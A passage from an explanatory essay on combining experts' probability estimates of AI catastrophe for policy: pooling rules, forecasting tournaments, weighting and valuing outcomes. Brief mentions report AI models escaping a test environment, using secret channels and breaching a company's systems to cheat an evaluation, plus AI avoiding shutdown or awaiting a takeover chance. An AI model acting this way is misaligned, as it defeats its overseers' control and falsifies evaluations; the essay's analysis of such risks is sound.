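Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The logarithmic pool beat the linear pool and the median, and extremizing improved it further. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the best power for extremizing was between 1.161 and 3.921. Powers in that range would turn the five advisers' 8.0% into anything from 5.5% to 0.007%. The researchers also chose the power after seeing the outcomes, which a government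 can't do.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) derives the same correction from a simple model in which each forecaster moves towards 50% to allow for what they don't know. Seaver (1978) found little difference between the linear and logarithmic pools in an experiment where 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions. But their probabilities all lay between 5% and 95%, where the two pools are usually close.

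A larger comparison covers 847 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, with 78 forecasters on a typical question. The table also includes the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does.

| | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log score, equal weights | Log score, recent forecasts weighted more |
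|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, log-odds times 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 | 0.386 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

The logarithmic pool does slightly better than the linear pool in every column. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improves the linear pool's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the logarithmic pool does.

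The evidence for extremizing is weaker. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 made the log scores clearly worse. A factor of 1.5 did better than no extremizing on recent questions, but finding it took trying more than one factor. Choosing the factor that would have worked best on the last 100 questions and applying it to the next one gave almost the same results over about 200 questions as not extremizing. The Metaculus community was too cautious before 2020 and much better calibrated afterwards, so its later forecasts needed much less of the correction that suited its earlier ones.

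Forecasters' excess caution might also explain why the logarithmic pool scores better than the linear pool. The logarithmic pool usually gives a more extreme answer, which helps when forecasters stay too close to 50%. One analysis of the Metaculus questions extremized both pools, each by its own best factor. Their Brier scores were then identical, and the logarithmic pool kept only a small advantage on the log score, so most of its original advantage may come from being more extreme.

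These tests may be a poor guide to combining estimates of AI catastrophe. The Metaculus forecasters could learn from questions that resolved within months or years, but nobody has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction. We also have no past cases from which to choose an extremizing factor.

The tests also come mostly from questions where the choice of rule matters less. When all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, the linear and logarithmic pools usually differ by less than three percentage points, compared with 16 points for the five advisers. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, so it would take very many questions about rare events to show which forecast was better. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs to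 know whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%.

Metaculus users tend to overestimate how likely the events they are asked about are to happen. This favors rules that give lower probabilities, as the logarithmic pool does when most answers are low. One of the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists is whether people who forecast AI catastrophe make the same mistake.

### A survey that gave both 1.6% and 9.6%

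In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. It put the chance that AGI, if built, would lead to an existential catastrophe at 15%, and said that an estimate below 3% would be a major change. A health economist entered an analysis that put the risk from AI systems out of human control at about 1.6%, and the argument that followed was largely about rules for pooling estimates.

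The economist surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, using six steps adapted from Carlsmith's chain. Combining the answers to each step with the logarithmic pool and multiplying the six results gave 18.7%. The economist then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers. The logarithmic pool of the 5,000 results was 1.6%, and the linear pool was about 9.6%.

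The simulations often gave low results because one low answer is enough to make a product small, and no high answer can make up for it. If four of six steps are at 60%, one is at 10% and the last is certain, the product is only 1.3%. About half of the simulations gave a result below 3%, while about 5% gave 50% or more. The economist concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that there is a small chance we live in one where it is terrifyingly high.

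Critics accepted that the spread was interesting but objected to the 1.6%. If the simulations describe worlds we might be in, the law of total probability requires the arithmetic mean. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it is easy and 49% if it is hard. The overall risk is then 25%. But the logarithmic pool of 1% and 49% is 9%, and anyone who bet at those odds would lose money on average.

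In 7.6% of the economist's simulations, the risk was above 35%. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in such a world, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

The economist conceded there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean and only weakly preferred the geometric mean of the odds. One argument for that preference was that the numbers came from a survey, so combining them was more like pooling people's forecasts than averaging over possible worlds. The economist also thought both sides were paying too much attention to single numbers. Suppose a house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician wired it, and a 1% chance otherwise. The owner should find out who wired it rather than act as if the risk were somewhere in between.

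The house example is a good argument for looking for more information, but it doesn't support the 1.6% figure. An owner who has to buy insurance before finding out which electrician is right should use the arithmetic mean. If the two electricians are equally likely to be right, a fair price reflects a 25.5% risk. A government is often in the same position, because it may have to act before anyone knows how hard AI is to control.

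It is also doubtful that the simulations describe possible worlds. One respondent might give a step 50% because it depends on something like a coin toss, while another might give it 50% because they think it is either nearly certain or nearly impossible and can't tell which. They believe very different things about the possible worlds, but the survey would record the same answer from both. The spread of the simulations measures how much people disagree, which isn't necessarily how much the risk varies between worlds.

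A separate objection was that the simulations mixed answers from different people. Suppose one respondent gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 99% chance. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for the first respondent and 94% for the second, and the arithmetic mean is 47%. If the simulations pick each step's answer from one of the two at random, nearly every simulation includes at least one 10% answer, and the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6%. This method treats a person's answers to the six steps as unrelated, but people who think AI is hard to control tend to give high answers to several of them.

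The economist called this the strongest argument against the method and calculated what happened without any mixing, by multiplying each respondent's own six answers.

| | Steps mixed between respondents | Each respondent's steps kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Linear pool | 9.6% | 17.3% |

The economist replied that answers to different steps were only modestly correlated, that merging some steps left the general pattern in place, and that a difference of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty covered several orders of magnitude. These points support the claim that the results are very spread out reasonably well, but they only weakly support the 1.6%, because mixing the steps lowered the logarithmic pool by about 30% and nearly halved the linear pool.

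The 1.6% also depended heavily on a few very low answers. When the economist removed the lowest tenth of answers, the logarithmic pool rose to about 7%. Nearly all respondents had put the overall risk above 1.6% when asked directly. For a government that wants to know what this group believes about the risk, 17.3% is the best of the four numbers in the table. The method behind it keeps each person's reasoning intact and averages across people, any one of whom might be right. The result is also close to the 15% that the essay was meant to challenge.

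### Which rule to use

The best rule depends on why the estimates differ. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another gives it a chance of one in a trillion. The logarithmic pool of the two is about one in a million, which sounds safe enough to cross, but few people would, because the second engineer has probably made a mistake or left something out of a calculation. If the second engineer had an excellent record and understood what one in a trillion means, though, that estimate would deserve the weight the logarithmic pool gives it.

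| What the official has | Main rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of one yes-or-no event from people with good records and similar information | Logarithmic pool | It has done best in tests and handles new evidence consistently |
| Estimates from people with rival theories, one of which is probably right | Linear pool | It follows the law of total probability |
| Probabilities of several outcomes for a decision table | Linear pool | The results add up and can't overrule unanimous advice |
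| Answers that include zeros, jokes or misunderstandings that the official can't check | Median | One bad answer can't move it far |
| Answers based on separate private evidence, with a known starting point | Multiply the evidence | The group knows more than any one member |
| A chain of steps from each person | Multiply each person's steps, then pool the totals | It keeps each person's reasoning together |

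Extremizing is missing from the table because it needs a record of similar forecasts by the same people, and nobody has one for existential catastrophes.

For most decisions about AI, the official should start with the linear pool, because the people who give probabilities of catastrophe often disagree about how the world works rather than about how to read the same evidence, and because their answers have to go into a table with several outcomes. But one very high answer can dominate the result, so the official should always report the lowest and highest answers, the number of people who answered, and the result under a second rule, usually the logarithmic pool.

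Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss reporting only the range, which for the five advisers is 0.1% to 95%. A range avoids the conflict between the axioms because it treats each event separately, keeps unanimous answers and gives the same result whether people update before or after pooling. But it can settle a decision only if the same action is best across the whole range, which will rarely be true when the range is this wide.

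The second rule shows whether the policy depends on the choice of formula. Suppose holding back would halve each of the five advisers' probabilities of catastrophe but raise the chance of a rival victory without a catastrophe by 40 percentage points. With the scores from the example of Ana and Ben, a rival victory is a fifth as bad as a catastrophe, so holding back is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 8 points. Under the linear pool, the risk falls from 24.4% to 12.2%, and the government should hold back. Under the logarithmic pool, it falls only from 8.0% to 2.6%, and the government should race. Without the adviser who said 95%, the government should race under the linear pool too, so the official needs to find out how much to trust that adviser's estimate.

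## Judging how far to trust each estimate

In the last example, the decision to hold back depended on the adviser who said 95%. Holding back would halve every adviser's estimate, and it is worthwhile only if it removes more than 8 percentage points of risk, so the pooled estimate has to be above 16%. The other four advisers average 6.8%. If the fifth gets a weight of $w$ and the others share the rest equally, the linear pool is

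$$p_{\text{lin}}=95\%\times w+6.8\%\times(1-w)$$

This passes 16% when $w$ is a little over 10%. An equal share would be 20%, so the official has to decide whether this adviser deserves at least about half that.

### Choosing whom to ask

The choice of people can matter more than the weights given to their estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, all about to attend a meeting on existential risk, gave their probability that humans go extinct or are permanently disempowered before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One critic guessed that the meeting's guests represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. The question didn't mention AI, so extinction in a nuclear war would also count. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently, and one wouldn't count a future in which humans'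 considered preferences still had a major influence.

The audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 gave even higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered the same questions before and after the talk. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range during an event that lasted about an hour. The book was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the audience was probably not a random sample of the public, and the question's assumption of unimpeded AI development may also have raised the answers. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

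Suppose an official pools these two groups with the 655 AI researchers who answered a similar question about the next 100 years in 2023, with a mean of 14.4%. The same answers give a linear pool of 20% if every person counts equally and 33% if every group does. Leaving out the Harvard audience, with the other answers unchanged, lowers these results to 16% and 24%.

Selection can easily produce differences this large. Suppose that among people who have looked into AI, 10% give catastrophe a 50% chance and the other 90% give it 1%, so the mean is 5.9%. If the worried people are 20 times as likely to make AI safety their career, they will make up 69% of the field, and the field's mean will be 35%.

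Safety leaders may still be right, even if people who worry about AI are more likely to join their field. Someone may go into AI safety because they studied AI for a year and concluded that it is dangerous, and that year of study is a reason to listen to them. People who think AI may kill everybody are also less likely to take a job building it, so selection can lower the estimates of those who do. An official can reduce both problems by choosing people on a basis other than their jobs, as AI Impacts does when it surveys researchers who have published at particular conferences. Asking people in the field what they would have said before they joined also helps.

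### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute also used its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether people who disagree about threats to humanity can persuade one another. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote out their reasons. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations.

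Hadshar, who worked with the institute to summarize the results on AI, reports these median estimates from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Extinction" here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| What AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
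| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction was 37 times the superforecasters' for 2050 and eight times theirs for 2100. Some participants argued that an AI would have little reason to spend resources killing the millions of people who live in remote places. Others replied that an AI might make the planet uninhabitable without trying to kill anyone, for example by cooling it for its own purposes.

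After four months of this, neither side had changed the other's mind much. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That is only weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expected dangerous AI to arrive after 2030 would have made the same forecasts.

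The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with even that drop. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so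 because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. A large part of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about when things will go wrong.

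The participants' main task was to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. Suppose a worried participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and thinks a question has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". If a "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2%, a "no" must raise it to 29.7%, because the two have to average out to today's estimate:

$$0.2\times6.2\%+0.8\times29.7\%=25\%$$

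One of the best questions for narrowing disagreement was whether METR or a similar AI-testing group would find that AI systems can do dangerous things such as copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The median pair of participants disagreed by 22.7 percentage points and could expect the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, to 21.5 points. A government that waits until 2030 for the answer will probably find that most of the disagreement remains.

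A surprising result could still change people's estimates more than the average one does. The sceptics told the institute that real demonstrations would sway them more than theoretical arguments would. Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, communicated over secret channels and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. It would be worth asking all 22 participants for new estimates after this incident.

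### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
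| Best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. But over all 38 questions, including ones on climate and weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters were closer, for example, on the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, though individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

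Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This is the most important result for p(doom), but it is still early because only 38 questions had resolved, and they covered less than three years. The next large batch resolves in 2030.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had forecast a best score of 32% on FrontierMath, a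 set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

Some forecasts over shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also fairly close on most other tests, though 20 percentage points too low on one.

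Anyone who gave a low probability of catastrophe *because* they expected slow progress should now raise it. A survey at the end of the tournament gives a rough idea of how much. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction by AI by 2100, which rose to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. If everyone became certain of AGI by 2070, the experts' median would still be six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times before. Being wrong about the speed of AI explains only a small part of this gap. The rest comes from disagreement about what AI and people will do once AGI exists, which scores on a mathematics test do little to resolve.

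### Three ways to set the weights

The simplest choice is to give everyone's estimate the same weight. This is easy to defend, and it stops the official from quietly favoring advisers who agree with them. But it can give a careless estimate as much influence as a careful one.

The second way is to weight people by their accuracy on test questions. In the best-known version, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate for quantities that the analyst can check. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. If the expert is well calibrated, then out of 20 true values, about one should fall below the low estimate, nine between the low and the middle, nine between the middle and the high, and one above the high.

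The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. Someone with 2, 8, 8 and 2 true values in the four ranges scores 0.62. Someone with 5 in each scores about 0.0001, because half of the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Cooke's weight is

$$w_i\propto C_i\times I_i$$

where $C_i$ is the calibration score and $I_i$ measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can earn weight with ranges that are too wide to be useful. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cutoff get no weight at all.

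Weighting by accuracy can help a great deal on ordinary questions. In a summer 2026 forecasting tournament, a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs trailed professional forecasters by an insignificant 0.26 points per question. A team of all 274 programs trailed them by 12.08 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

For AI catastrophe, though, the result depends on which test questions are used. Suppose an official starts with equal weights for the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, which gives a linear pool of 1.7%. The official then multiplies each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. Averaged over the four AI results in the table, the superforecasters gave 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, so the experts get 72% of the weight and the pool rises to 2.3%. If the official instead treats the four results as separate evidence and multiplies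 the probabilities, the experts get 98% and the pool rises to 3.0%. This is too confident, because all four results reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. With all 38 questions, the groups did about equally well and the pool stays near 1.7%.

The official also needs separate weights for advisers' estimates of rival victory. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with excellent records on AI capabilities have done much worse on politics and geopolitics. For instance, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, is roughly on track in its technical forecasts, but it also predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Even a perfect record of predicting AI's mathematical progress is therefore little evidence that an adviser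 can predict whether Beijing would respond to an American pause.

The third way is to give less weight to each person in a group that shares sources. Suppose each adviser's error has the same variance and is unrelated to the errors of people outside their group. If a group has $k$ members and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the weights that make the pool's error smallest on average are

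$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Someone who shares sources with nobody gets a weight of 1, while two people with a correlation of 0.8 get 0.56 each. The weights then need scaling to add up to 1. The effect on the five advisers' weights depends on which of them have been talking to each other.

| Who shares sources (correlation 0.8) | Weight of the adviser who said 95% | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
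| Nobody | 20% | 24.4% |
| The advisers who said 20% and 95% | 13.5% | 17.3% |
| The advisers who said 0.1%, 2% and 5% | 31.7% | 37.3% |

The government should hold back in all three cases, though only just in the second.

A large group can contain surprisingly little independent information. The average of $n$ equally reliable people is as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

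people whose errors are independent. If the correlation among the 59 safety leaders were only 0.3, they would be worth about three independent people. Nobody knows the real figure. But when Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events that would change people's minds, one of the most informative for both groups was a change of mind among their own peers.

An official can ask advisers what they have read and whose judgment they rely on, then check whether the recommendation changes under a few plausible correlations between their estimates. For p(doom), this is more useful than Cooke's method. A sensible start is to weight everyone within a like-minded group equally, and to give each member of a large group less weight than each member of a small one. The official can use test scores to decide close cases, and should rely on them more for near-term questions, such as how soon AGI will arrive.

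### Forecasts that nobody can score

The usual way to judge a forecaster is to specify an exact outcome and a deadline, then wait to see what happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this works poorly when the outcome is human extinction. Nobody would be alive to score the forecasts after an extinction, and we would learn very little from survival. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Survival until then would favor the second person's estimate by a factor of only 1.11, because the second gave survival a 99.9% chance and the first gave it 90%.

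Ordinary bets fail for a similar reason, since someone who bets on extinction can never collect. A worried person could instead take the money now and repay it later if everyone survives. At a normal interest rate of 5% a year, a loan of $100 grows to $163 after ten years. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction in that time should be willing to promise $181, because they expect only a 90% chance of having to repay it. But that raises the interest rate only from 5% to 6.1%, and a lender might ask for the extra 1.1 points just because the borrower might go bankrupt.

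Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and short-term events that can stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. For questions about dates after 2030, the persuasion tournament therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. They scored higher the more accurately they predicted other people's forecasts.

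Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what other careful people will answer. This gives them a reason to think carefully about a question that will not resolve in their lifetime, and the organizers can calculate the scores immediately. It works best if careful people tend to end up near the truth, because the best guess at their answer is then also a good guess at the truth. If they share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting that mistake. For example, someone who privately believes that the risk is 5% but knows that everyone else will say 0.4% earns the most by predicting 0.4%.

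In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. The median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. For AI experts, it was 0.24% in the top fifth, which was only five people, and 3% overall. This may not mean that people with better judgment worry less, because superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Predicting colleagues' forecasts well doesn't show that those forecasts are right, so an official shouldn't use these scores as weights for p(doom).

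Another approach is to score forecasts of smaller disasters. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast the harm that AI will do, from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest disaster at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The smaller disasters will happen often enough to check the forecasts. But these checks help us judge forecasts of extinction only if small disasters and extinction have similar causes. An AI system waiting for a chance to take over might cause no disasters until then.

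AI forecasters also have weaknesses on the questions where the government most needs them. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But in the summer of 2026, both AI forecasters and the best humans gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A decision between racing and holding back depends on conditional questions, so for now the official should treat an AI forecaster as one more adviser.

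### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against basing policy on these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that without past cases or an accepted theory, forecasters have no knowledge that makes their guesses better than anyone else's. They add that a democratic government should be able to justify restrictions to citizens who reasonably reject the beliefs behind them, and that someone else's intuition about extinction doesn't provide that justification.

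Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called Hubinger's 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that a famous forecaster's reputation takes the place of evidence, and that averaging many baseless numbers produces another baseless number. She notes that estimates of extinction by AI ran from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group in the persuasion tournament. She also thinks that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing, such as fraud with fake videos.

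Gunitsky, a political scientist, distinguishes risk, where we know the distribution of outcomes, from uncertainty, where we have no cases to estimate it from. Percentages make an existential threat look like a lottery with known odds. Hinton said 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said in the same interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Even an accurate estimate might not help. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The company could have forecast demand perfectly and still built the wrong machines, because it gave little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

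Together these are strong objections, and the tournament evidence strengthens them. Months of discussion barely changed anyone's estimates, and forecasters' short-term accuracy has not shown whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. The format of a question can also change the answers enormously, as it did for the college graduates.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid judging the probability, because its decision implies one. In the choice at the start of this section, a government that accepts the other assumptions is acting as though the risk were below 16% if it races, and above 16% if it holds back. Refusing to write a number down only makes the judgment harder to criticize. The lack of data is also no reason to assume that the risk is small, since someone who says 0.1% has no more past extinctions to learn from than someone who says 20%.

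This reply shows that the government needs some view about whether the risk is above or below 16%, but not that anybody's estimate of 12% or 20% is reliable enough to provide one. A government may also have reasons for its decision that don't depend on the probability of extinction, such as a treaty it has already signed. And the 16% figure depends on guesses about how much holding back would help and how bad a rival victory would be.

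Shendruk goes too far in treating all hunches as equally baseless. On the questions that resolved, the tournament's participants were clearly more accurate than the public, and their median forecast was more accurate than most of their individual forecasts. Those questions were short-term, so the results don't establish that pooling works for extinction, but they show that judgments made without a formula can contain information. Gunitsky accepts the percentages as long as everyone understands that they measure personal confidence. The complaint about distraction raises a fair question about how a government should divide its attention, but it doesn't affect whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

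The objections do rule out relying on small differences between estimates. No method described so far can reliably distinguish a 13% risk from a 12% risk, so the forecasts give no real support to a policy that is right at one of these and wrong at the other. Harford's story is also a good reason to ask advisers how a catastrophe would happen, so that the government can tell whether its policy would prevent it.

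### Replacing a point with a range

An official can report a range and check whether the same action is best at both ends. One sceptic in the institute's follow-up said that a 1% chance of most people dying and a 25% chance should lead to the same policy. This is right for measures with small drawbacks. Suppose a testing requirement would remove a tenth of the risk, and the government considers its drawbacks as bad as a 0.05% chance of catastrophe. The requirement is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.5%, so people who say 1% and people who say 25% should both support it. They should disagree about a measure with large drawbacks, such as holding back, which has a threshold of 16%.

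The official should decide how to set the range before seeing the answers, because otherwise they can choose whichever end suits the policy they already prefer. The lowest and highest answers make a poor range, because one strange answer can stretch it almost from 0% to 100%. The middle half of the answers is steadier, and for the 59 safety leaders it ran from 14% to 50%. But this range shows only how much the chosen people disagree, and if they share a mistake, the true probability can easily lie outside the range.

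With only five advisers, a better rule is to leave out each one in turn and recalculate the linear pool. The results range from 6.8% to 30.5%, which includes the 16% threshold, so the official should further question the adviser who said 95%. With equal weights, the pool stays above 16% as long as this adviser's estimate is above 53%. The government should therefore still hold back if the adviser admits to exaggerating and lowers the estimate to 70%, but it should race if the other advisers find a mistake that brings the estimate down to 40%.

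## Ranking outcomes of different severity

The 16% threshold for holding back depends on a guess that a rival victory is one fifth as bad as an existential catastrophe. If it were half as bad, the threshold would be 40%. Forecasts can't determine the right fraction because it depends on what people want, but an official can ask people for it as carefully as for a probability.

### The outcomes and the gamble question

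The official first needs a list of outcomes that don't overlap. "Existential catastrophe" is too broad, because it covers extinction, disempowerment and, on many people's definitions, permanent tyranny. A victory by either the rival or the official's own country could also end in tyranny. The values below come from an invented official's answers.

| Outcome | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Success under an international project | Several countries build and control advanced AI together | 1.05 |
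| Success under one's own side | The official's country builds it first, controls it and stays free | 1 |
| Rival victory with working AI | The other country gains lasting, decisive power but doesn't impose permanent authoritarian rule | 0.8 |
| Permanent authoritarian rule | Any government, company or person rules the world for good | 0.4 |
| Disempowerment | Humans survive, but AI systems control the future | 0.2 |
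| Extinction | Everyone dies | 0 |
| Worse than extinction | For example, AI keeps people alive in permanent misery | −9 |

A person's ranking of outcomes isn't enough to predict how they will choose between gambles. We also need to know how much better they think one outcome is than another. Suppose two officials both prefer their own side's success to a rival victory, and a rival victory to extinction. Each can either accept a certain rival victory or take a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of extinction. The official who thinks a rival victory would be almost as good as success refuses the gamble, while the one who thinks it would be almost as bad as extinction takes it.

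Health economists measure such distances with a question called the standard gamble. Success under one's own side gets a value of 1 and extinction gets 0. The official then asks: "Suppose a rival victory is certain, but you can replace it with success for our side at some risk that everyone dies. What is the highest risk you would accept?" At the highest acceptable risk $q$, the two options are equally good, so the value of a rival victory is

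$$v=(1-q)\times1+q\times0=1-q$$

An answer of 20% therefore gives 0.8, the same value as in the Ana and Ben example. The next table applies three answers to the earlier choice, in which holding back halves the risk of catastrophe but raises the chance of a rival victory by 40 percentage points. Like the earlier example, the table treats every catastrophe as if it were as bad as extinction.

| Highest acceptable extinction risk | Value of a rival victory | Hold back if the risk of catastrophe is above |
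|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 72% |

Someone who answers 1% would rather let the rival win than take a 2% risk of extinction, while someone who answers 90% would accept an 89% risk of extinction to stop the rival from winning. The official should tell people what their answers imply, because they may want to change them.

Valuing an outcome better than success under one's own side takes a different gamble. If the official would accept at most a 5% risk of extinction to get an international success instead of a certain national one, the international success is worth $1/0.95$, or about 1.05.

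For an outcome worse than extinction, extinction becomes the certain option. The official asks what chance $r$ of the terrible outcome the person would accept, with success otherwise, rather than let everyone die. The value is then

$$v=-\frac{1-r}{r}$$

An answer of 50% gives −1, 10% gives −9, 1% gives −99 and 0.1% gives −999. It is hard to tell 1% from 0.1% by feel, but an answer of 0.1% makes the outcome about ten times as bad. An official who gets a value in the negative hundreds should therefore check whether the recommendation would change if the value were much closer to zero.

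The answers should also be consistent with one another. In the first table, a rival victory has a value of 0.8, permanent authoritarian rule 0.4 and extinction 0, so authoritarian rule is exactly as good as a coin toss between the other two. If the official would clearly prefer authoritarian rule to the coin toss, at least one of the values 0.8 and 0.4 is wrong.

A few people can't use the scale because they think extinction would be good. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed small samples in the United States and China about extinction within the next 100 years. About two-thirds in each country called it bad, but 7% of the Americans and 9% of the Chinese called it good.

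### What is lost when everybody dies

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two, but he thought the reverse, because only extinction takes away the whole future.

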